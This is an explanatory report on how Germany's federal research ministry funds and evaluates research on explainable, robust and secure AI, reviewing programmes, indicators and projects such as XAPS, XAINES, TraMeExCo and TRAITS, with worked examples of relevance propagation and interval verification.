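# The German research ministry's funding of trustworthy, explainable and secure AI research

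## How the ministry awards research money and how it measures success

Germany's federal research ministry funds a large share of the country's public research on artificial intelligence. Part of the money goes to trustworthy AI, meaning systems whose results people can understand, that withstand errors and attacks, and that respect law and ethics. The ministry was called the Federal Ministry of Education and Research (BMBF) until 2025, when the government that took office on 6 May reorganised the ministries and renamed it the Federal Ministry of Research, Technology and Space (BMFTR). The minister is Dorothee Bär. *Bilanz des ersten Regierungsjahres der Bundesministerin für Forschung, Technologie und Raumfahrt* (Bundesregierung, 2026), a government reply to the Greens in parliament, covers her first year.

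Explainable AI means methods that show people why a system produced an output, such as which part of an X-ray image led it to report a fracture. A robust system keeps working correctly when its inputs are unusual, noisy or deliberately manipulated. A secure system also protects its training data and inner workings from people who want to steal or corrupt them.

The ministry gives researchers project funding or institutional funding. Project funding pays for a defined piece of research over a limited time, usually after a competition. In April 2024 the BMBF was running 25 project funding programmes, according to the government reply *Ausgestaltung und Administration der Projektförderung des Bundes* (Bundesregierung, 2024). Institutional funding supports a research organisation as a whole on a continuing basis. The cybersecurity centres CISPA, ATHENE and KASTEL receive permanent funding. Project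 results are easier to judge because each project has a stated aim, a budget and an end date. A centre has a broad mission, and its staff often combine permanent funding with grants from elsewhere, so it is hard to tell which money paid for a given paper.

### From the call to the final report

*Digital. Sicher. Souverän.* ("Digital. Secure. Sovereign."), the federal government's research programme for IT security, describes the award procedure (Bundesregierung, 2021). A grant under the programme normally starts with a funding call, which the ministry publishes in the federal gazette and on its website. The call sets out what the ministry wants to fund, who can receive funding and on what terms, and the criteria for both stages of selection. This is the most open step in the procedure, because anyone can read the call and later compare the finished projects with it. The choice of topic is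 harder to trace, since the ministry prepares its calls through technology analyses, talks with specialists and, at times, an advisory group.

Applicants send a short outline to one of the agencies that run calls and supervise grants for the ministry, such as the project management agency at the German Aerospace Center. The outline usually describes a joint project in which several partners each receive their own grant. Little about these outlines becomes public. When members of parliament asked in 2022 who had applied under two calls on right-wing extremism, the government said there had been 169 outlines for one and 28 for the other, but withheld the applicants' names as personal data.

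The outlines compete with one another. In the IT security programme, the ministry and its agencies reserve the right to consult an independent committee of experts, so outside review is optional. A year later, the government told parliament in firmer language that panels of reviewers assess proposals against the criteria in the call. Outsiders can check those criteria, but the programme text does not commit the ministry to publishing whether independent experts took part in a particular IT security decision or how they ranked the unsuccessful proposals.

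Consortia that rank high enough are invited to submit a full application, though some calls skip the outline and take full applications at once. The ministry commits itself only when it issues a written grant notice, and it says it can name a sum only once that notice is legally in force. After that, anyone can look up the recipients, sums and running times in the government's online grant catalogue. In the 2022 figures, the ministry funded 19 projects recommended by reviewers from the 169 outlines on right-wing extremism and racism, or about one in nine. This is only a rough guide to the odds in AI calls, which may be more or less competitive.

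Projects end with a final report. The 2021 programme mentions project reports only as information that the ministry uses to steer its funding. If a report is public, readers can compare the results with the aims in the call and look for the papers, software or patents that the researchers list. Recipients write these reports themselves, so a claim that a method works needs support from a published experiment.

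The government argued that this procedure makes project funding economical, because competition, quality control and constant adjustment of the programme ensure excellent research and so get the most out of a given sum. This argument infers the value of the research from how the ministry selects projects. Careful competition makes good projects more likely, but only results can show that they were good. The government limited its argument to grants awarded through published calls and added that other funding may need its own economic assessment.

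### The AI strategy and the Hightech Agenda

Calls for research on trustworthy AI, including a 2019 call on explainable machine learning, are part of a wider policy that began with the national AI strategy of 2018. A year later, the government counted 15 new funding measures in its progress report, *Zwischenbericht ein Jahr KI-Strategie* (Bundesregierung). They covered basic research, autonomous driving, microelectronics, IT security and production technology, and were open to universities, research institutes and companies. The figure includes all published measures and does not show how many projects had started or what they had found.

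The government updated the strategy in 2020, and in 2023 the BMBF added an AI action plan that gave priority to turning research into economically and socially useful applications. The current framework is the Hightech Agenda, which the cabinet adopted on 30 July 2025 (opening chapter of the federal research report, Bundesbericht Forschung und Innovation, 2026). AI is one of its six key technologies. According to the report's technology chapter, *Schlüsseltechnologien und technologische Souveränität*, the government wants Germany to generate ten per cent of its economic output on the basis of AI by 2030, and to develop the technology responsibly and for the common good. Only the economic aim has a numerical target, and Germany could meet it using AI systems that nobody can explain.

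According to the same chapter, six AI competence centres, five of them at universities, receive permanent funding of about €120 million a year, half from the research ministry and half from the state in which each centre is located. Until the end of 2025, the digital ministry also funded MISSION KI, an initiative that developed quality and testing standards for trustworthy AI applications. National improvements in trustworthy AI therefore may not be due to the research ministry's funding alone.

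### The IT security programme and what follows it

*Digital. Sicher. Souverän.*, which reached parliament in June 2021, set out the German government's plan for the BMBF alone to provide more than €350 million from 2021 to 2026. The predecessor programme also had more than €350 million, for 2015 to 2020. Both periods last six years, so each programme comes to more than €58 million a year. On these rounded figures, funding did not grow, and inflation has since reduced what the money can buy.

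The programme covers all IT security, so neither sum is an AI budget. Its topics include the security of AI systems, quantum-resistant encryption, data protection, disinformation, mobile networks and connected cars. The ministry's half of the cost of the six AI competence centres is about €60 million a year, roughly the yearly average for the whole IT security programme.

The programme ends at the end of 2026, and its successor is not ready. In February 2026 the BMFTR published key points for a new federal programme on cybersecurity research. The ministry intends to involve a group of experts from research, industry and practice. The Cyberagentur, a federal agency that commissions high-risk security research, welcomed the key points in March and said the ministry's plans overlap with its own work on subjects including secure and trustworthy AI in cybersecurity. It also asked for clear responsibilities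 and warned against duplicate structures.

The cabinet will not discuss the new programme before the first quarter of 2027, and the programme will start later that year. These dates come from osna.fm's *Germany's Cybersecurity Strategy Faces Funding Gap Without Clear Successor Plan*, which retells a Frankfurter Rundschau article about a ministry reply to the Greens. The retelling contains at least one mistake, since it credits the 2021 programme to a coalition that took office months after parliament had received it. Still, the timetable is consistent with the ministry having only key points in February. Ayse Asar, the Greens' research spokesperson, objected that security research needs steady support without funding gaps.

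Some grants can continue during a gap between programmes, although for the moment there is no successor with its own budget, goals and measures of success. Early in 2025 the BMBF published FITS 2030, a framework for research on technological sovereignty that includes both AI and cybersecurity. It runs initially until 2030, and the ministry can extend its scope at any time, according to Hannover Messe's *For more new technologies "Made in Germany"*. New competitions also continue to open. *KI-Cybersecurity-Competition*, by the funding consultant Handschuh (2026), describes a BMFTR contest for AI-based defence against cyberattacks, with up to €2.5 million in funding and an application deadline of 18 January 2027.

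### Indicators and the promised evaluation

The government set out measures of success for the 2021 programme in some detail. The two main ones are Germany's level of IT security and the contribution of IT security to technological sovereignty, which the government defines as the ability to understand, develop and produce key technologies in Germany or Europe. It proposed to judge these by, among other things, the number and severity of security incidents and the use of security products from German and European makers. It also proposed to count the research projects that would not have happened without the funding. Each of the programme's seven strategic goals has further indicators, including patents, start-ups, doctorates in IT security, open-access papers, the number and efficiency of privacy-friendly AI solutions, and the number of countries with European-style data protection.

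The list contains no starting values, targets or deadlines, and the government kept the right to adjust it later. A reader in 2026 can therefore look up the number of patents or start-ups but cannot tell what number would have counted as failure.

Incident counts are the least reliable measure of what research funding achieves, because they depend so heavily on what attackers do. When the Federal Office for Information Security presented its report for 2026, Green members of parliament pointed to a flourishing market for attacks as a service, state and semi-state actors, and the growing use of AI (Grün Digital, *BSI-Bericht mahnt*, 2026). Research grants change none of this in the short run, and better detection can even raise the count. In 2021 the Bundesregierung acknowledged that research has only an indirect influence on thefts of data and intellectual property, but it did not attach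 the same caveat to the headline figure for incidents.

Start-up numbers have a similar weakness. In its one-year report on the AI strategy, the federal government cited a 62 per cent rise in German AI start-ups within a year and a count of 214 in June 2019. The strategy dates from 2018, so few of its projects can have begun by then, let alone produced a company. Venture capital and excitement about AI are likelier causes. Patents, jobs and export shares also depend on the business cycle and the decisions of large firms. A single patent can still count as evidence if its inventors worked on a funded project and the invention matches the project's subject.

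Doctorates and open-access papers are linked much more directly to the funding. Grants pay the salaries of doctoral researchers, and papers commonly name their funders, so an outsider can trace a thesis or an article to a particular project. Counts of theses and papers show that work took place, but not that it was good, that anyone used it, or that the same people would have written less with a different grant.

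The most relevant indicator for trustworthy AI is the number and efficiency of privacy-friendly AI solutions. It could show whether the funding had an effect if the ministry published a list of these solutions, with the project behind each one and some measure of use. However, the government did not define "solution", so a laboratory prototype counts as much as a product that hospitals use every day.

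The best indicator in principle is the number of projects that would not have happened without the funding, since it shows what the funding changed. It is also the hardest to measure, because it requires comparing consortia that narrowly won with those that narrowly lost, and finding out how many of the losers did the research anyway with other money. Outsiders do not know which outlines failed, so only the ministry and its agencies, or an evaluator with access to their files, can make this comparison.

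The government promised an evaluation after the programme's end, to check whether it had reached its goals and what effect it had had, but gave no date and named no evaluator. Until then, the ministry uses grant data, project reports and conversations with the people it funds to adjust the programme. The government mentioned a stocktaking of the predecessor programme, but the finding it quoted was that researchers struggled most with a lack of finance and economic risk. This supports the case for public money but doesn't show what the earlier €350 million achieved. It is unclear whether a full evaluation of either programme is already public.

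In August 2021, before the programme had produced results, the liberal FDP, then in opposition, argued in its *Kleine Anfrage zu Agilität, Kommerzialisierung und Evaluation als (verpasste) Chancen* (2021) that the government's approach allowed no objective assessment of performance in information and communication technology. It also complained that application and commercialisation received too little attention. Parliament gets some independent help from the federal audit office, the Bundesrechnungshof (2025), which reported to the budget committee on the ministry's finances for 2026 and announced that it would publish the report after the budget debate. However, auditing a whole ministry's budget is different from evaluating one research programme.

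### The 2022 dispute over grants

In the summer of 2022, complaints exposed a weak point in the award procedure, the wait between a favourable review and a binding notice. Researchers and scholarly associations accused the BMBF of delaying grants, dropping funding lines and refusing extensions. Scientists on short contracts bore the resulting uncertainty. The best-known case was BioTip, a funding line on tipping points in ecological and social systems, which the ministry closed to new projects two years before its official end. Members of parliament from the Left party collected the complaints in a formal question, citing the German Sociological Association, which reported postponed project starts, late notices and a lack of openness about funding policy. The association also said that when staff fell ill or took parental leave, some projects could not get even extensions that required no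 additional funding.

In its reply, *Budgetkürzungen in und Streichung von Programmlinien des Bundesministeriums für Bildung und Forschung* (Bundesregierung, 2022), the government denied that it had broken commitments. It said it had withdrawn no legally valid grant, stopped no running project to save money and imposed no general freeze. It blamed the strained budget after the pandemic and Russia's attack on Ukraine, but pointed out that the BMBF had €20.38 billion for 2022, about €173 million more than the previous government had planned. It acknowledged that some follow-on projects would get less money or none, and that 19 projects on right-wing extremism and racism and five junior research groups would start six months late. The government said the ministry had not ended BioTip early, but had decided against new projects in a further phase.

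Much of this answer is compatible with the complaint, because the government defended the grants for which it had issued notices, while many of the critics were waiting for a notice or had planned their research around a second phase. A team whose methods assume work until 2025 can lose the later half of its programme without the government breaking a legal promise. The Left's members of parliament raised this problem with BioTip, saying that the first phase would yield interim results but that the final results were at risk. The government replied that the running projects would publish their results in 2023 and that no investment had gone to waste.

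The critics named no AI funding line. Besides BioTip and the research on right-wing extremism, they mentioned lines on the social effects of the pandemic, women in research, cultural heritage, social solidarity and East German history. AI projects may still have been affected. The members of parliament had asked for a full list of lines that the ministry planned to cut, suspend or delay, and of those where notices were late. The federal government declined to provide one, arguing that unfinished administrative procedures belong to the core of the executive's own responsibility. Its annex of funding lines includes a €120 million federal and state initiative for AI in higher education, but this shows only that the line existed. Finding out whether a particular AI project was delayed would require comparing the start date its applicants had planned with the date the grant began.

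## Grants for explainable machine learning and what they produced

In 2019 the BMBF opened a funding call titled "Erklärbarkeit und Transparenz des Maschinellen Lernens und der Künstlichen Intelligenz" (explainability and transparency of machine learning and artificial intelligence). Machine learning systems derive patterns from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Even the developers of large neural networks often cannot follow how an input led to an output, which is why people call such models black boxes.

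One grant from the 2019 call went to two universities, a Fraunhofer institute, a software company and a car parts supplier, so companies could take part as well as public research institutions. It is unclear how much money the call awarded in total or how many projects it funded. The ministry also ran separate calls for machine learning research. Their aims included explainability, robustness and estimates of how likely a prediction is to be wrong, according to DLR Projektträger, the project management agency at the German Aerospace Center. The 2019 call may therefore account for only part of the ministry's spending on explainability.

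### XAPS: explaining faults on a production line

The project Explainable AI for Automated Production Systems (XAPS) received €1,197,498 under six grant codes, 01IS19084A to F, according to its final report, *Explainable AI for Automated Production Systems (XAPS)* (Ehl, Hellmeier and colleagues, 2023). The report names only five recipients: the research institute Fraunhofer ISST, the universities of Koblenz-Landau and Stuttgart, the software company Old World Computing, and the car parts supplier HELLA. Another partner, iTAC, had left the consortium, which probably explains the sixth code, and the others redistributed its budget. Over three years, the grant averaged about €80,000 a year for each of the five recipients, and most of it paid for staff.

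The project started in January 2020. The University of Stuttgart's *XAPS* gives December 2021 as the end date, but the work continued until December 2022. Ehl and colleagues report that the total cost stayed within the plan despite the extension.

XAPS set out to predict product faults on automated production lines early and explain them, so that operators could adjust the line. Sensors monitor each step, but a product can pass every check and still turn out faulty because materials, machine settings and maintenance interact in ways that no single check covers. The University of Koblenz's *XAPS* also makes a more ambitious promise, to help users judge how reliable a result was and whether a pattern in the data reflected a cause or only a correlation.

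The partners built a dashboard for HELLA's production data that combines two kinds of model. In the tool from Koblenz, engineers describe each production step with its inputs, measurements and limits, and the software searches the description for six types of problem. Ehl and colleagues give the example of a radar sensor. One station updates the sensor's firmware, and the next screws the sensor to a plastic base. Because the sensor is sensitive to force, the tool marks the screwdriver in red, along with the measurements and limits that concern force. Such a warning is easy to follow because an engineer entered the facts behind it.

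Old World Computing built the other model, which learns from past production data. It uses measurements from early stations and the settings of all stations to predict which parts will later become scrap. The company tried linear models, decision trees and several other types, and chose gradient boosted decision trees, which combine many small trees, because they predicted best on validation data. The final report states that the quality of the explanations depends heavily on the quality of the predictions, but it gives no accuracy figure.

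The University of Stuttgart then added four methods for explaining these predictions. All four use only the model's inputs and outputs, so they still work if someone replaces the model. LIME, a method from 2016, fits a simple model to the predictions around one case and takes the explanation from that simple model. An individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot shows how the predicted risk of failure for a single part changes as the software varies one measurement through all the values in the dataset and holds the rest fixed. Averaging these curves over all parts gives a partial dependence plot, which shows that measurement's general influence. A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to the inputs that would change the prediction from failure to pass, for example a lower screw force.

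Counterfactuals come closest to the promise about causes, and Ehl and colleagues describe them in causal terms, but they show only what the model would have predicted from different inputs. If a worn machine causes both a high force reading and a cracked casing, a lower reading may change the prediction while the casing still cracks. To test whether changing a setting prevents defects, HELLA would have had to change it on the production line and count the defects, and the final report describes no such trial.

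The HELLA team tested the demonstrator with a production planner, a line operator, a quality engineer and an analyst. The partners had defined 15 possible use cases. The team judged that the demonstrator fully met eight, including showing the reason for a weakness and the station responsible, and met four more with some shortcomings. One of these four, an alarm for critical failures, needed small additions. The other three use cases needed better explanations in words, for which the partners suggested follow-up work with large language models.

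The final report contains no verdict on the remaining three use cases: showing possible solutions, examining quality station by station, and proposing other machine settings. Two of them concern what an operator should do about a fault, which was the purpose of explaining it. The report also has no figures for scrap avoided or time saved, so the test shows that experts found most of the planned functions in the software, but not that production improved.

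HELLA used the dashboard as a prototype. The company had meanwhile set up other platforms with similar functions, and was using what it had learned from XAPS to develop more reports and dashboards. Extending the system to new production lines still needed work. Old World Computing gained a reusable product, an add-on for building user interfaces on the data analysis platform RapidMiner.

The XAPS publication list is less convincing. Its five publications deal with software security, conflicts between security and fairness requirements, the monitoring of software models, and incentives in the European data project GAIA-X. None has explainable AI in its title, though one conference talk does. The number of papers does not show whether any of them improved the explanation of AI.

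### XAINES: explanations as stories

The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) tried another form of explanation in XAINES, which ran from September 2020 to August 2024. Many existing methods produce numbers or heat maps that laypeople struggle to interpret. DFKI wanted to use narratives instead, meaning sequences of causally linked events, and to let users ask questions about them.

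DFKI distinguished domain narratives, which recount events such as the activity that sensors recorded on a building site, from machine learning narratives, which explain a model's predictions. The centre intended the narratives for developers, specialist users and interested laypeople, and chose use cases in autonomous driving, construction and medical decisions.

DFKI also says that XAINES follows the 2019 call, which leaves open whether the centre won the money in competition or received it directly. The project's final report, *XAINES* (Müller, 2024), lists DFKI as the sole recipient, under the code 01IW20005. The XAPS codes begin with 01IS, a difference that may indicate a separate funding route but does not prove it. Whether DFKI had to compete matters for judging the grant, because the government justifies project funding largely by the competition between proposals.

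Seven DFKI departments took part. Müller acknowledges that each normally pursues its own agenda, and the project chose loosely connected components and shared datasets over one complete system. Some of its early work linked language to pictures. AttrLostGAN, published in 2021, generates an image from boxes that a user places on a blank canvas and labels with objects and attributes, such as a brown horse or a cloudy sky. The team later extended the method to whole sentences.

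IMoS, from 2023, generates the full-body movements of a virtual figure from an instruction that names an action and an object. The researchers trained and tested it on about 1,300 sequences of people handling objects. They measured the error in joint positions and the diversity of the movements, among other things, and asked viewers to compare the results with those of other methods.

Both systems turn words into pictures or movement, whereas an explanation has to turn a model's decision into words. Software that can draw a red bus on a road has learned something about how language relates to images, which a narrative explanation also needs, but it cannot explain to a passenger why a self-driving car braked. Müller presents this work as a foundation for narrative explanations. The viewers in the IMoS study judged the movements, so the study does not show whether people understand an AI decision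 better when it is explained as a story.

XAINES also overlapped with other BMBF grants to DFKI. DEEPLEE (2017 to 2020) dealt with explaining neural language models, and ExplAINN (October 2019 to September 2022) dealt with explaining deep learning in driving and medical diagnosis. Because DFKI had so much related work, it is hard to tell what XAINES alone contributed.

### TraMeExCo and layer-wise relevance propagation

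The BMBF project TraMeExCo, short for Transparent Medical Expert Companion, set out to develop explainable AI for examining tissue samples, assessing pain and analysing heart signals. Its partners were the University of Bamberg and two Fraunhofer institutes, HHI and IIS, according to Fraunhofer IIS's *Explainable Machine Learning in Medicine*. The pain assessment software detects movements of individual facial muscles in videos, such as a contraction of the eyebrows, and infers from them whether a patient is in pain.

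Bamberg and HHI both worked on layer-wise relevance propagation, a way of tracing a neural network's output back to its input. A network consists of layers of simple computing units called neurons. Each neuron receives numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight that the network learned in training, and adds up the products. These products are the inputs' contributions. The method takes the network's final score, for example for "tumour", and calls it relevance. It then passes this relevance back through the network, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels of the image. At each neuron, the inputs share the relevance in proportion to their contributions:

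relevance of an input = relevance of the neuron × contribution of the input ÷ sum of all contributions

For example, a neuron might have a relevance of 8 and two inputs that contributed 3 and 1. The contributions add up to 4, so the first input receives 8 × 3 ÷ 4 = 6 and the second 8 × 1 ÷ 4 = 2. The total is still 8. If an input feeds several neurons, its relevance is the sum of the shares it receives from each. At the end every pixel has a relevance, which the software displays as a heat map over the image.

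The simple rule can exaggerate the inputs' influence when contributions nearly cancel out. If the contributions are 3 and −2.9, they add up to only 0.1, and the inputs receive 240 and −232. The total is still 8, but the heat map would suggest an enormous influence in both directions. Researchers therefore use modified rules that, for example, add a small number to the sum or treat positive and negative contributions separately. Different rules can produce different heat maps for the same decision.

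Fraunhofer IIS says the BMBF funded TraMeExCo but not under which call. The money may have come from the ministry's calls for machine learning research rather than the 2019 call on explainability. The institute describes the project's aims and methods but reports no findings, and it is unclear whether doctors made better diagnoses with the system's help.

### Whether an explanation matches the model

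The main objection to this kind of research is that an explanation can look plausible and still be wrong about the model. Suppose a network recognises pneumonia by a marker that one hospital prints in the corner of its X-rays. An explanation that points to the lungs would satisfy a doctor but misrepresent what the network did. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects how the model reached its output.

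Samek and Schmid (2025) acknowledge that explanations from outside a model are not always faithful to its behaviour in *Nachvollziehbare KI*, a white paper on traceable AI from the German expert network Plattform Lernende Systeme. All four XAPS methods work from outside. The problem is most obvious with LIME, because it explains a simple stand-in for the model. An ICE plot shows the model's own predictions, but for invented parts, some of which may combine measurements that never occur together on a real production line. Such methods are still the only option when a company does not give outsiders access to its model.

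Unfaithful explanations can also cause legal harm. Under European data protection law, people have a right to an explanation of how an automated process used their data to reach a result. If a bank refuses someone a loan and gives a plausible but false reason, that person will contest the false reason instead of the real one.

Researchers can test an explanation's faithfulness by altering the inputs it ranks as most important and checking whether the prediction changes more than when they alter randomly chosen inputs. They can also scramble a network's learned weights. If the heat map hardly changes, it cannot have depended much on what the network learned.

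The XAPS final report describes no test of whether the explanations on the screen reflected how the model reached its predictions. Old World Computing checked the predictions against data that the model had not seen, and HELLA's experts judged how useful the dashboard was. In HELLA's view, employees quickly reject a system whose results they cannot understand, and the partners wanted the explanations to help win acceptance for the dashboard. This gave them an incentive to favour plausible explanations, which can win acceptance just as well when they are false.

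The risk is greater with narratives, since a fluent story can persuade people whether or not it is accurate. Müller lists validating explanations in realistic settings among the aims of XAINES, but the measurements for IMoS concern the quality of generated movements rather than explanations. The TraMeExCo researchers planned to estimate the uncertainty of predictions. This can help a doctor decide how far to trust a diagnosis, but it does not show whether the heat map is right.

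Samek and Schmid defend imperfect explanations by arguing that people, too, often fail to give good reasons for their decisions. In their view, explanation methods can reveal only some aspects of a model's behaviour, and a complete account of a complex system is unrealistic. They also see the methods as an engineering tool. If a heat map highlights the hospital's marker, an engineer can remove the marker from the training images, retrain the network and check whether it still makes the same mistake.

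This defence works well for developers, because they test the explanation when they make the repair. It is weaker for a line operator or a patient, who usually has to trust the explanation without testing it.

Large language models add to the difficulty. With newer methods, researchers can find groups of neurons that respond to a particular topic, such as biological weapons, and can sometimes intervene there. Samek and Schmid still see a need for tools to inspect and control large models, and for standard toolkits that correct a model without retraining it. They add that companies use only some of the methods researchers have already developed, while asking for others that do not yet exist.

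Ehl and colleagues note that most research on explainable AI deals with images and text, while production data from factories is usually confidential and differs from one plant to the next. Methods designed for such data were still lacking when XAPS ended. The partners suggest adding a language model to the dashboard, but say that this model would have to be explainable too.

### The 2026 call on hybrid AI

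Samek and Schmid advise developers to check whether a simple model that people can understand unaided would serve the purpose. In February 2026 the ministry published a funding call, "Innovative Grundlagen für KI-Methoden und ML-Modelle" (innovative foundations for AI methods and machine learning models), for hybrid AI, a compromise between such models and black boxes. Hybrid systems combine machine learning with explicit rules or known physical laws.

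BMFTR's *New Funding Strengthens the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses a simulation to explain the idea. The learning part recognises complex patterns and makes predictions, while the rule-based part ensures that the results obey known physical laws. Developers can build in these laws by penalising violations during training, or by having the software reject or correct impossible results afterwards. The ministry expects the combination to make decisions more reliable and, because people can read the rules, easier to understand. It hopes the approach will also reduce false statements (hallucinations).

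XAPS added explanations to a finished model without changing it. In a hybrid system, the rule can help produce the result. If the software rejects a prediction because it would violate the conservation of energy, citing that rule faithfully explains the rejection. This answers the objection about plausible but false explanations, but only for the part of the system that the rules control. Many predictions can obey the same physical law, and the choice among them still comes from the machine-learning part, which may be as opaque as before.

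Applicants to the ministry's call can combine neural networks with logical deduction, formal proof or models of cause and effect, according to Schrötter (2026) in the funding newsletter *Forschungsportal-Mailliste DE-Förderinfo*. The ministry is also interested in methods that undo what a model has learned from manipulated data. It will fund research on AI agents only if formal or symbolic methods demonstrably make them more robust, more general and easier to follow.

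The ministry does not want projects that simply make models larger, and it prefers demonstrations on small models. It also excludes projects that aim to use AI in fields such as medicine and predictive maintenance, to avoid overlap with its other funding. A direct successor to TraMeExCo would therefore not qualify, although the ministry mentions more precise diagnostics as a possible later use of the results.

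Funding is capped at €2 million for up to three years, according to *Call for proposal*, a notice sent to researchers through the Max Planck Society. Projects can receive more money for an extension of up to two years. If the cap applies to each project, the largest grants will be about two-thirds bigger than the one for XAPS.

In the notice, the ministry also asks for reproducible results, including new benchmarks and evaluations. It had already seen a need for shared benchmarks in an earlier call on resilient and efficient models (BMBF, 2023). Benchmarks for hybrid AI would be most useful if they tested whether a system's rules help people predict its behaviour accurately or correct it, since greater system accuracy alone would not show that anyone understands the system better. Applicants had until 30 April 2026 to submit outlines, so it is too early for results.

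## Grants for AI robustness, security, privacy and ethics

An engineer can learn from an explanation that a network relies on the wrong part of an image, but an attacker can still exploit that weakness. In its 2021 programme for IT security research, the German government predicted that a huge number of digital systems would contain AI within a few years, so AI security would affect all of them. It concluded that research on securing AI had to move much faster than security research had for earlier technologies.

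The government set no date or measure for this demand. The examples of future work listed below it concern encryption, new chip designs and quantum computers. The research tasks for AI appear earlier in the programme, in a part on trust in information technology, where the government called for AI that people can control at every level of its use and for comprehensive certification of AI applications. It also asked how certification could keep pace with constantly changing software, since a certificate for an older version may be of little use after an update.

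### Using AI for security and securing AI

AI can protect computers, for instance by spotting unusual network traffic or finding flaws in program code. Attackers can also use it to guess passwords or alter malware until virus scanners miss it. AI systems need protection too. In an adversarial attack, someone slightly changes an input to make the model misinterpret it, for example by putting a sticker on a stop sign. In data poisoning, an attacker adds manipulated examples to the training data. In model extraction, the attacker sends a model many queries and trains a copy on its answers.

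These subjects overlap in the government's own lists. Neural fuzzing, in which a learning system generates odd inputs until a program crashes, is on both the list of defences and the list of attacks. The text under the heading "creating security through AI" is mostly about manipulated training data and ways to verify where data came from, which concern the security of AI itself. The difference between using AI for security and securing AI still matters for judging grants, because funding an AI-based virus scanner does not by itself make the scanner harder to fool.

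Several of the ministry's competitions fund the use of AI. One, a call on AI in civil security research, had a deadline of 14 February 2020, according to Forschungsportal Sachsen-Anhalt's *Förderinfo vom 30.10.2019* (2019). BMBF's *Approved projects from the call "Artificial Intelligence in Civil Security Research"* lists AIFER, a joint project that combines earth observation with data from the internet to help disaster managers make decisions. The 2026 contest for AI-based defence against cyberattacks also funds the use of AI.

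Funding for AI security is harder to identify. The German federal government included IT security in its 2019 count of AI funding measures but named no call, sum or project for it, so the count does not show whether any of the money went into protecting AI. The 2026 call on hybrid AI covers one part of AI security, the repair of models trained on manipulated data. In 2019 the economics ministry was also planning an institute for secure AI systems at the German Aerospace Center, for infrastructure that uses outside data, such as satellites, air traffic and energy networks.

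The best-documented programme on the subject, Robust and Secure Machine Learning, is run by the Cyberagentur, a federal company under the joint lead of the defence and interior ministries, so it is not part of the research ministry's funding. According to the Cyberagentur's *AI training under fire*, the programme has €25 million of federal money over five years, and its three remaining consortia are now working on protecting AI training from manipulation.

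### The 2023 call on resilient models

BMBF's *Richtlinie zur Förderung von Forschungsprojekten zum Thema „Flexible, resiliente und effiziente Machine-Learning-Modelle“* (2023) directly addressed robustness by calling for research on flexible, resilient and efficient models. It offered each selected project up to €2 million, normally for up to three years. Outlines were due on 12 January 2024, according to Bayern Innovativ's *Promotion of efficient machine learning models* (2023), so three-year projects are probably still running.

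Applicants could choose among four subjects. The first was resilient learning algorithms. Researchers were to describe the limits of current models and then develop methods that cope better with changing environments, unforeseen situations and worst cases. The second was building existing knowledge, such as physical laws or logical relations, into models. The third was improving scientific simulations with machine learning, so a team could win a grant for speeding up a climate simulation without making any AI system more trustworthy. The fourth was foundation models, which are large models that can handle many different tasks. The ministry wanted less hallucination, less bias and good results from small models.

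Some of the terms should make the results easier to judge. Projects have to demonstrate the benefit of their methods in use cases before the grant ends, and publish any benchmark datasets they develop. They should also examine conflicts between robustness and other aims, such as accuracy, explainability and fairness. This is useful because a model can become more robust by ignoring fine details that it needs for difficult cases. The ministry limited the use of results to Germany, the European Economic Area and Switzerland, which is hard to reconcile with publishing benchmarks that anyone can download.

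The BMBF excluded projects that aim to use AI in IT security, medicine, human resources, predictive maintenance and several other fields, to avoid overlap with its other funding and to broaden the range of research. Read literally, the IT security exclusion rules out an AI-based virus scanner but not research on protecting a model from attack. The ministry's interest in worst cases also suggests that such research would fit, since attackers deliberately try to cause them.

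The exclusion causes trouble for projects that involve both robustness and IT security. For example, a system that detects intruders in a hospital's computer network has to be robust, because attackers will vary their traffic until the detector classifies it as normal. Robustness is the subject of the call, but the system's purpose is IT security, which the call excludes. The researchers could study robustness on a neutral problem such as road signs, or they could apply under the IT security programme, where reviewers may regard basic work on learning algorithms as a side issue. If they split the work into two applications, they may have to deal with two agencies, since DLR Projektträger ran the 2023 call and VDI/VDE Innovation + Technik handled a 2020 call on IT security.

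The division keeps the two programmes from paying for the same work and sends security proposals to reviewers who know how attackers behave. But researchers may test "robust" models only against fog, noise or poor lighting, and those models may then fail when an attacker searches for an input that breaks them. Nobody outside the ministry can count the proposals that fit neither programme.

### TRAITS and set propagation

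TRAITS ("trustworthy AI by set propagation"), a project in a Franco-German funding line for AI, is based on a method that calculates a model's outputs for a whole range of inputs at once. This covers inputs that individual tests would miss, since testing a model on even a thousand altered inputs does not show how it will respond to another.

Suppose a neuron receives two sensor readings, a and b, and computes

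y = max(0, 2a − b)

In y = max(0, 2a − b), the max function replaces negative results with zero, as many neural networks do at each neuron. The sensors measure a = 1 and b = 0.5, but each reading can be off by 0.1, so a lies in [0.9, 1.1] and b in [0.4, 0.6]. The smallest a and the largest b give the smallest result, 2 × 0.9 − 0.6 = 1.2. The largest a and the smallest b give the largest result, 2 × 1.1 − 0.4 = 1.8. Both are positive, so the max function changes nothing and y always lies in [1.2, 1.8]. If a car brakes whenever y exceeds 1, no measurement error or manipulation within these limits can stop it from braking.

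In a larger network, the software passes the ranges from one layer to the next until it has a range for the final output. The ranges tend to become too wide along the way, because simple interval arithmetic ignores which values depend on the same input. For example, one neuron might compute a + b, another a − b, and a third might subtract the second result from the first. The a cancels out, so the true result is 2b, which lies in [0.8, 1.2]. Interval arithmetic uses only the ranges of the two intermediate results, [1.3, 1.7] and [0.3, 0.7], and combines their extremes to get [0.6, 1.4], which is twice as wide as the true range.

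If every layer doubled the width in this way, the range after ten layers would be about a thousand times too wide. It would still contain every true output, but it would also cross almost any threshold, so the software could not certify the network even if it were perfectly robust.

Researchers can reduce the problem by tracking shared inputs. They write a as 1 + 0.1s and b as 0.5 + 0.1t, where s and t each lie between −1 and 1. The third neuron's result is then 1 + 0.2t, which gives the exact range. Mathematicians call sets of this form zonotopes. Zonotopes handle addition and subtraction exactly, but when a neuron's range includes both negative and positive values, the max function produces a bent shape that the software has to enclose in a larger zonotope. The software can avoid this loss of precision by treating the negative and positive sides as separate cases, but 50 such neurons can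 produce up to 2⁵⁰ cases, more than a quadrillion.

Even a tight bound holds only for the range of inputs that the engineers specified. A sensor error of 0.1 is easy to specify, but describing every way to paint over a road sign or rephrase a request to a chatbot is much harder. A stable output can also be wrong, since a network may classify a tumour as healthy tissue however the image varies.

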